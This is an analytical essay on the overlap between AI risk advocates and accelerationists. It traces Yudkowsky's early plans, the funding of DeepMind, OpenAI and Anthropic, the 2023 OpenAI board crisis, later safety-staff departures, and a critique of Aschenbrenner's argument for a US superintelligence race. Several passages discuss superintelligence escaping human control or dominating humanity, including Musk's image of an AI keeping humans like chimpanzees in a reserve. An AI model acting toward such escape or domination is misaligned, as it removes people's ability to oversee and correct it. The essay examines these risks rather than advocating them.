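Shear placed ordinary techno-optimists, including Andreessen, far from both groups because they see AI as one more useful product. He thought the investors who had added "e/acc" to their names "just like technology and are against regulation". Their policy position is close to e/acc's, but they have a very different view of what AI is.

Favouring every technology except advanced AI is good evidence that some risk advocates share an attitude to progress with accelerationists, but not that they share a political programme. Bensinger and Andreessen could support the same bill on nuclear reactors, but they would oppose each other on almost any serious bill about superintelligence, the subject that gave both camps their names.

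### Risk advocates who are not techno-optimists

Bensinger's joke doesn't describe every risk advocate. As Brennan pointed out, people can worry about AI without being transhumanists, and Torres is one example. Some religious and populist opponents of AI distrust the technology industry as a whole. According to Shear, left-wing critics of large technology companies want to regulate AI for the same reasons they want to regulate Facebook.

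Others are hopeful about technology but do not treat AI as a special case. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, argues that deeper knowledge gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Nielsen sees superintelligence as one instance of this problem, which also arises with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and climate change. On this view, society needs a better general way of making powerful technologies safe, and would need one even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

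## Shared origins, from transhumanist mailing lists to the AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, spent the first years of his career trying to build one as fast as possible. On January 1, 2000, aged 20, he announced his plan, with a target date of 2010, on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for the first organised transhumanists (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE*). As Truthdig noted, Nick Bostrom also posted on this list, and another former Extropian, Ben Goertzel, gave "artificial general intelligence" its name.

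*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software. Companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and their profits would support an AI industry. The plan also called for rich believers in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If governments regulated AI anyway, the plan said supporters should fight or evade the rules, and the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

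An accelerationist could have written most of that in 2023. But Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He thought it was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist in time to prevent that. So the argument for building AI first, before something worse happens, is older than any of today's leading AI companies.

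### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant benevolent, so safety was part of the mission from the start, but Yudkowsky did not yet really believe he could fail at it.

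He told the story in a series of essays in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalled growing up believing that people who worried about technology were the villains of history. In about 1998 he heard other enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to control, and realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. He still planned to build AI at full speed, but now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he criticised his younger self for finding "new justifications for just the same plan".

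According to another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky had also assumed that a superintelligence would necessarily be supremely moral. Bostrom later denied this in his orthogonality thesis. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on the problem, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he described how someone might design an AI with benevolent goals. The Singularity Institute also began to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects, according to a notice it placed with a nanotechnology think tank (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

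Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking. He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw what it would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and ran the best project available. He now compared taking the risk to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, and decided that he should not go on until he knew the ground was safe.

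He gave up the schedule but kept the goal. In 2007 the institute made Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. As late as 2015 the institute's mission included building a smarter-than-human AI itself, "as necessary". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the institute's reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute argued that the first powerful AGI needs good goals, so somebody has to work out how to provide them, then either build the AGI or pass the theory on to whoever does. Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps.

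### The mailing list, the blogs and the conferences

At first the network mostly spread ideas. Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligence and existential risk, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote on it. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it and used his posts there to launch LessWrong in 2009. LessWrong soon supplied people as well as ideas, and the institute called it a key place for recruitment.

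The blogs also reached the founders of effective altruism. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that its writer knew of the institute only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president, but was interested because so many people in the community thought carefully about how to do as much good as possible. In 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute's work on AI risk with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei was on their first call, ten years before Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

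Much of the money came from the investor Peter Thiel. He matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. He also founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that ran from 2006 to 2012, with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But in a talk at the 2009 Summit, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, not a robot uprising. By 2011, the Singularity Institute's strategic plan included a remark that its ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley".

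### How DeepMind got its first money

Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house and asked him to back DeepMind, the company he and Legg were starting with Mustafa Suleyman. Torres told this story in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* and put Thiel's investment at $1.85 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel gave £1.4 million (about $2.2 million at the time) of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Torres's figure looks like the same sum at a much later exchange rate. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder.

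Tallinn had a much smaller part in funding DeepMind than Thiel, though critics often name them together. A commenter who appears to be Tallinn wrote, under a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $6 million when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million to $650 million. Thiel and the other early investors made roughly fifty times their money.

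The Summits also helped create the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter. According to Timelines, they played "a key causal role" in getting its co-founder Max Tegmark interested in AI risk. The conferences therefore helped start both a leading AI company and one of the industry's best-known opponents.

### Why people who feared AGI decided to build it

Two years before DeepMind existed, Legg argued for building AGI first in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about his own folly. He thought that making AGI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would lose the race, and their work would be "unlikely to affect the future of humanity". He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important.

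Yudkowsky replied that safety ruled out most of the possible designs, so engineers could not add it to a finished machine. He said other AGI researchers were ignoring problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", and he did not want their speed to decide his own. In the essay, he had guessed that the thought of a rival winning frightened many of them in a way that the thought of killing everyone did not.

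Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that Legg's kind of argument is sometimes right. Taking fewer precautions can make sense if it stops somebody more reckless from winning, but people go wrong when they apply the argument in a biased way.

Some simple algebra shows where the bias can enter. Let x be the chance of disaster if the careful people stay out and somebody careless builds AGI, and c the chance if the careful people build it. Suppose that by joining the race they win with probability w, but that the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds s to the risk whoever wins. The risk is x if they stay out and wc + (1 − w)x + s if they join, so joining makes the world safer only when

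w(x − c) > s.

If careless AI builders would cause a disaster 30% of the time and careful ones 20%, and the careful ones have a one in four chance of winning the race, their joining it lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If their joining also speeds up the race, and the extra hurry adds more risk than that, they should have stayed out. Founders are likely to overestimate both their chance of winning and how much safer they are than their rivals, and they have little reason to examine how much risk the extra hurry adds.

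Sam Altman made the argument in almost its pure form in 2015, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May of that year he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with Thiel among the backers. In another email from the lawsuit, written in early 2016, Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", much like the fear of rivals that Yudkowsky had described.

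Altman was less solemn in 2015, when he said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world" but predicted some great companies in the meantime. Salon quotes the remark without the prediction about companies.

Anthropic repeated the pattern in 2021, with OpenAI now cast as the careless rival. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start it, so this time the new company took staff from the old one, along with their knowledge of training large models. Tallinn led a first funding round of $124 million. Investors in such a round buy shares, although Salon says he "donated" $25 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives heavily to effective altruist causes, also invested. Many of the early employees were effective altruists.

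DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could not all be the careful company that reached AGI first. Each new entrant made the others less likely to get there first and gave them another reason to hurry. Acting on the belief that AGI was coming anyway also made it more likely to come.

### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Torres concluded in the Salon article that risk advocates have done more to accelerate AGI than the accelerationists have, and that without them there would probably be no AGI race. The best evidence for this comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted to shut down his company, and he knew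 about DeepMind's funding only from outside. But he was one of the people who decided to start OpenAI, so his account of that decision is good evidence.

The links differ in how much probably depended on them.

| Link | What passed along it | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel to DeepMind, 2010 | Most of the first money, after an introduction at the Summit | A later or poorer start |
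| Tallinn to DeepMind, in later rounds | Money for about 1% of the company | Much the same |
| Yudkowsky to OpenAI's founders, by 2015 | The idea that AGI was possible and dangerous | Perhaps no OpenAI, though Google would have carried on |
| OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021 | Staff | Many of the same people building AI at OpenAI |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz to Anthropic, 2021 | Part of a $124 million round | Probably other investors, perhaps with less interest in safety |

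Deep learning owed little to this network of people. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had already paid for the development of these chips. Google bought the team's company the next year. In 2017 Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These people had ordinary scientific and commercial motives.

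Investors also soon needed little persuading. Thiel's first cheque mattered a great deal to DeepMind, but *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, reports that he liked it in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it was too expensive and too mainstream. In 2014 Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders fought a bidding war over DeepMind, although the company had not yet done "anything of note", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

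The risk advocates are harder to defend in OpenAI's case. Google had invented the transformer, but OpenAI was quicker to train much larger versions of it. According to the LessWrong post, DeepMind underestimated in about 2019 how much models improve with scale, and fell behind for a while as a result. Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic led much of OpenAI's work on scale, including GPT-3 in 2020. They took AI risk seriously, and they probably made powerful language models arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years. They did so by building the models rather than by warning about them. Hardware also limited how much earlier GPT-3 could have come, since nobody could have trained it on the chips of 2010.

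Torres's claim that there would be no race without these people therefore goes too far. The large technology companies would probably still have built much the same models for search, advertising and translation. But some might never have made AGI their declared goal, which supports Torres's narrower argument in Truthdig that profit alone does not explain why they chose it.

The comparison with accelerationists is also a little unfair because e/acc began in 2022, when DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already existed. Thiel weakens the comparison further. He funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind because he wanted the Singularity to come sooner, so a good part of what Torres counts as the doomers' contribution came from a man with an accelerationist's motives. Apart from him, the people in this history who connect to the AI companies are mostly risk advocates. Neither Verdon nor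 Andreessen played any part in founding the three companies.

Nadia Asparouhova took nearly the opposite view from Torres. She wrote in The New Atlantis that the people who worried about AI "weren't the ones driving its development", and that rich technologists supported them much as a financier might support the arts. That fairly describes the Singularity Institute, which started a programming language for AI in 2001, cancelled it in 2003 and never built anything powerful. But Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after co-founding DeepMind, and Amodei has spent his career at the front of AI research while warning about its dangers.

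Risk advocates have not agreed on how much of the blame is theirs. Yudkowsky has put much of it on Musk. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival, because it destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation. Tallinn has been more ambivalent about his own part, saying that it was great to have a company as focused on safety as Anthropic, but that starting another AI company was also a kind of proliferation.

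## Changes of side and splits inside the AI companies

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. One was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three did not work at the company: Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They said publicly that Altman had not been candid with them but gave no example. Within a week Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were off the board.

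### How far ideology explains the board crisis

Journalists had very little information about Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, and many explained it as a conflict between doomers and accelerationists. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), published two days after the dismissal, said that "doomers and boomers" were fighting for control of AI. The Daily Beast's headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, gave a similar explanation. An opinion piece in Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, called Altman's return "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists. Quillette (2023) summarized the more lurid accounts, in which effective altruists had used their 4–2 board majority to remove the accelerationists.

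This was partly true. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a self-described doomer, as interim chief executive. But Toner and McCauley held only two of the board's six seats. D'Angelo kept his seat when they lost theirs, and Sutskever regretted his part within three days and signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Altman was also an unusual accelerationist, since he had signed the statement on extinction risk and asked governments to regulate companies like his own.

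Toner later gave a different explanation, telling the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as reported in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. In May 2024 she said in a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, as quoted by Fortune (2024). A law firm that investigated the affair for OpenAI also blamed a breakdown in trust, though it did not think Altman's conduct had required his removal. Both sides had reasons to play down safety, since Toner did not want to look like a zealot and OpenAI did not want to look reckless.

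According to PYMNTS, she also complained that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Any director might object to the first, but the second would matter most to a director who thought the product could kill people. So even if ideology did not start the quarrel, it may help explain how seriously some of the four took Altman's lack of candour.

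It explains the ending less well. The staff's letter complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with" its mission. Toner said she had made the remark in reply to an OpenAI lawyer who was trying to intimidate the board. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to its mission and not to investors, so the remark is less fanatical than it sounds. The journalist Kara Swisher read the affair as a fight between the profit-making and non-profit sides of the company. Investors and employees with shares wanted Altman back, and their financial stake was reason enough without e/acc's arguments about thermodynamics.

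### From studying AI to speeding it up

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks and forecasts AI progress, announced a start-up called Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett aimed to automate the entire economy, and planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn people's jobs. Besiroglu estimated the market by adding up everyone's wages, which came to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide, Arab Times reported. The company would start with office work, since manual work also needs robots.

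Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor", according to Fortune. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was more polite but expected the automation of most work to be "a huge loss for most humans". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Jeroen W feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with ties to effective altruism start a company that mainly makes AI more capable. Yet one investor in Besiroglu's company, Marcus Abramovitch, describes himself as an effective altruist and told reporters that the team had "thought deeper on AI than anyone I know", according to Tech Edition (2025).

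Elmore's word implies that the three had been on her side. But Epoch measured AI rather than campaigning against it, and it already had dealings with the industry. In December 2024, critics complained that it had been slow to disclose OpenAI's support for one of its benchmarks. The founders said they started Mechanize because current AI was too unreliable and forgetful to deliver most of its economic value, which suggests they did not expect superintelligence within a year. Barnett's view that society tends to regulate technology too much also fits Mechanize better than PauseAI. The founders may therefore have gone to work on what they had been forecasting without changing sides.

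### Musk's reversals and Thiel's turn

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (*The Silicon Man*, Arena Magazine). Later that year he compared building AI to "summoning the demon" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

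*Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that on October 4, 2026, Musk gave up the term "AI" for "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", which President Trump had just made the official name. Musk's post about the bootloader followed early the next morning. He now called what he had dreaded in 2014 "a great success condition". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. He and Dean Ball of OpenAI both read it as a wish to replace humans with machines.

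Two weeks later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, asked him about his swings between warning and building. According to the Chinese version published in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk answered that the danger to humanity was still there and that he had never denied it. He said no single person could stop the race, so he could either watch or take part, and by taking part he might be able to steer it. He doubted that people could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He hoped instead to make AI truthful and curious, so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping, and he expected it to treat humans roughly as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

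Musk's forecast has barely changed in twelve years, and he says his belief in the danger hasn't either. His remedy did change, and apparently so did his feelings about whether humanity is a stage on the way to something else. This is some of the best evidence Torres has, because Musk went from supporting the doomers' petition to joining the accelerationists' business with the same picture of the future. But his argument that somebody will build it, so it had better be him, is also the one Altman put to him in 2015, and it is convenient for the owner of an AI company.

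Peter Thiel seems to have changed his position the most. He once funded Yudkowsky's institute, and in late 2023 Gulf Times still listed him among the Silicon Valley figures who had embraced AI safety. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science and gave Yudkowsky as an example, according to recordings obtained by The Washington Post.

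But Thiel gave that money hoping for a faster Singularity, when the institute still planned to create a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's position has since changed much more than Thiel's.

### The people who left

Several of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned that May, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and went to Anthropic. Sutskever left the same week and founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Both men therefore still worked for companies competing to build advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasts and governance, left without joining a competitor. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former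 employees' shares.

The departures of 2026 drew far more attention. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, rather than on safety. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

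According to *Scoop*, an interview by Mills (2026) for Axios, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He gave those up but kept his shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on.

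After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

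Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all regard the danger as serious, but they disagree about whether a careful company does more good by being careful than harm by competing. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, described safety researchers there as feeling trapped, because less conscientious people would take their company's place if it stopped, and they might take part in an enormous harm if it went on. Benton left for METR to assess the companies from outside. He thought that just holding progress at its present pace could count as a win.

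David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wrote that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example and proposed running AI laboratories more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

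Robinson attacked the accelerationists' best reason for optimism, that engineers learn from each failure. But his argument doesn't depend on any view about posthumans, and an aircraft inspector might have made much the same one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also quotes his praise for his former colleagues, who "work hard, and try to make good choices".

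Five days later Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow, in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He began by admitting his own mistake. For years he had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would deal with it in time, because he needed to believe that to go on doing work he loved. After ChatGPT, he could no longer believe it. Bengio accepted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is a real reason to stay. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

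Bengio also had an interest of his own, because his letter was partly a recruitment notice for LawZero, his non-profit, which is also building advanced AI. He wrote that LawZero lacks "time, and people like you".

### What the crossings prove

| Who | The move | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | From the pause letter to xAI | His remedy, and perhaps his hopes for humanity | His forecast and his belief in the danger |
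| Mechanize's founders | From measuring AI to building tools for it | Their work | Their interest in automation, and perhaps their opinions |
| Thiel | From donor to opponent of Yudkowsky | His view of the people he had funded | His wish for faster progress |
| Leike | From OpenAI to Anthropic | His trust in his employer | His work on alignment |
| Coxon | From building AI to warning about it | His willingness to take part | Apparently, his hopes for superintelligence |
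| Bengio | From AI research to warning about it | His view of the danger and how near it was | His belief that people can build safe AI |

If the camps disagreed only about whether superintelligence will turn out well, we would expect people to change sides when they change their minds about that. Bengio changed his mind about the danger, but he had never belonged to e/acc or the older transhumanist network. Musk says he changed sides without changing his mind, and Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but made the opposite choice. In the cases of Musk, Hubinger and Coxon, the two sides share a forecast and a fear but disagree about what to do.

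Torres would point out that Coxon, the year's most famous defector, kept his former employers' worldview when he left. In an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, Coxon suggested that the public would eventually come round to his view, which Torres took to mean a TESCREAL future. Stewart flatly disagreed. On Torres's reading, Coxon still wants what his former employers want, but later and more safely.

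Easy movement between jobs is weaker evidence of a shared ideology. Only a handful of companies can use a pretraining researcher's skills, so these researchers will keep meeting each other whatever they believe. Lawyers often move between prosecution and defence, which shows that they had the same training and accept the same legal system, but the two sides of a trial are still opposed.

Personal sacrifice is better evidence, though mainly of sincerity. Kokotajlo and Coxon would hardly have risked so much money over a difference they thought trivial, but that doesn't show how large the difference is. People have made great sacrifices over small differences within a single church, and Elmore's charge of treason is an insult people reserve for their own side.

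The main evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Friendships around San Francisco cannot easily explain why so many researchers are worried. Open Philanthropy's grants show who paid for what, but they are a poor guide to belief. For example, Open Philanthropy was a main funder of Epoch, and three of Epoch's researchers later founded Mechanize.

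The evidence on career changes is anecdotal and skewed toward cases that drew publicity. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, while someone who moves from a safety team to a product team without posting about it goes uncounted. A fair test would list everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in, say, 2022 and record where they work now. Professional profiles could supply most of the job changes, but finding out whether people had also changed their minds would require surveying the same group repeatedly.

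## Situational Awareness, an essay that argues for both danger and racing

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. He was 22 and worked on their superalignment team. He says he asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Before OpenAI, he had helped run a charity for Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once one of effective altruism's largest donors.

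That June, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. He dedicated the 165-page essay to Sutskever and thanked Leike, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman for "formative discussions". But he concluded that the United States must build superintelligence before China does.

In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner rejected both camps. He credited the doomers with foresight but called their thinking "ossified" and said the indefinite pause they wanted was unworkable. He called the supporters of e/acc "a sham" and "real stagnationists", because they can dismiss the danger only by assuming that AI will never be much more than a good chatbot. His own position, which he called "AGI Realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "We need to not screw it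 up."

### Counting in factors of ten

The forecast depends on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new algorithm needs a tenth of the computing power to reach the same result, it has the same effect as using ten times as many chips. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated how much effective compute had grown between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, and how much it would grow in the next four years.

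| Source of growth | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | Forecast for 2023 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, probably about 100 |
| Both together | About 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, probably about 100,000 |

He added a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which lets a model make better use of abilities it already has. For example, engineers can let it reason step by step, use a web browser or check its own work. On one set of METR's tasks, the original GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. Better training after the main run, plus tools and software to organise its work, raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner also thought GPT-4 could reason usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, and that it might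 complete whole projects if it could continue for the equivalent of months.

Aschenbrenner argued that GPT-2 wrote roughly like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a clever high-school student. Another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert, so he thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's projected 100,000-fold gain is slightly higher than his trends imply. He says that computing power and algorithms each improve about tenfold every two years, which makes a 10,000-fold gain over four years. The higher figure needs a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he called plausible rather than very likely. The comparison with children is also only an analogy, since nobody has a scale on which the step from preschooler to high-school student equals the step from student to researcher.

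### A decade of research in a year

The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, begins with a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner calculated that the chips available in about 2027 could run AIs equivalent to 100 million human researchers. If these AIs found better algorithms ten times as fast as people do, they would make a decade of progress in a year and make AI another 100,000 times more efficient.

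He did not expect a million times more research effort to make progress a million times faster, because the automated researchers would still need to run experiments and would have to share a limited supply of chips. But he thought they could get ten times as much from each chip by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well. Colleagues had told him that doing so could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computing power on most projects.

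The best objection Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to the leading models if extra researchers speed up progress that much. Aschenbrenner also accepted that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, but guessed that this would delay progress by only a couple of years.

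### Where the race enters the argument

Most of these premises come from people who warn about AI. Aschenbrenner adds two about China.

| Premise | Who else holds it |
|---|---|
| AGI could arrive within a few years | Many people in both camps |
| It will then improve itself very quickly | Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
| Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and failure could be catastrophic | Most risk advocates |
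| Whoever leads could dominate everyone else | Bostrom, who called this a "decisive strategic advantage" |
| China could catch up | Many national security officials |
| A Chinese victory would be disastrous, and no treaty could reliably prevent it | Some officials and accelerationists |

The first four premises could support a ban just as easily as a race. A government that believed them and had no rival would have good reason to go slowly. The argument for racing depends on the last two premises, which Aschenbrenner defends in *The Free World Must Prevail*.

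His model for military dominance was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thought a superintelligence might create such a lead in a year or two, and perhaps even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

Aschenbrenner expected China to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Chinese firms could already make adequate chips, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, which mattered because the largest future computing cluster might use 100 gigawatts. AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that a spy might learn the key ideas behind a model in an hour's phone call. A dictator with obedient robot police could then make his rule permanent. Aschenbrenner admitted that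 he did not know what China's leaders intended, but he did not want to depend on their restraint.

He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that cheated on a treaty might come to dominate the world.

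His remedy was a government effort he called "The Project". In *IV. The Project* he predicted that the leading companies would merge "voluntarily", that Congress would spend trillions, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2028. He thought private companies could not keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He considered ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the situation might change every week. He said he would almost never recommend this much government involvement in an industry, and he wasn't confident that officials would do the job well.

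### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner's main argument for racing is also an argument about safety. If America is only two months ahead of China when AI begins to improve itself, it would risk losing its lead by stopping to check whether the system is safe. If it is two years ahead, it can "cash in" six months of the lead to work on alignment. Once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

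This argument is more careful than the older case for building AGI first, because it requires the leader to slow down before the end. But racing does not always lengthen a lead. Suppose the United States is on course to build superintelligence in four years and China in six. If the Americans double their speed and the Chinese do not react, the lead grows from two years to four. If the Chinese double their speed too, they finish in three years and the Americans in two, so the lead shrinks to one. When the Americans double their speed, their lead grows only if China speeds up by less than 50%.

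Theft matters even more, because if China can copy the finished model at once, the lead is close to zero however fast the Americans work. Better security would lengthen the lead without speeding up development, so risk advocates can support it without supporting the race. *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, from Richard Hanania's blog, called some of Aschenbrenner's security proposals "low hanging fruit" but asked whether his wider argument might provoke China.

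The leader would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail because the temptation to rush ahead would be too great, but an American president would feel the same temptation. He imagines officials who see worrying signs in their latest system and consider a three-month delay, just as spies report that China has stolen the model. A president who believes that a few months could decide the century might well carry on.

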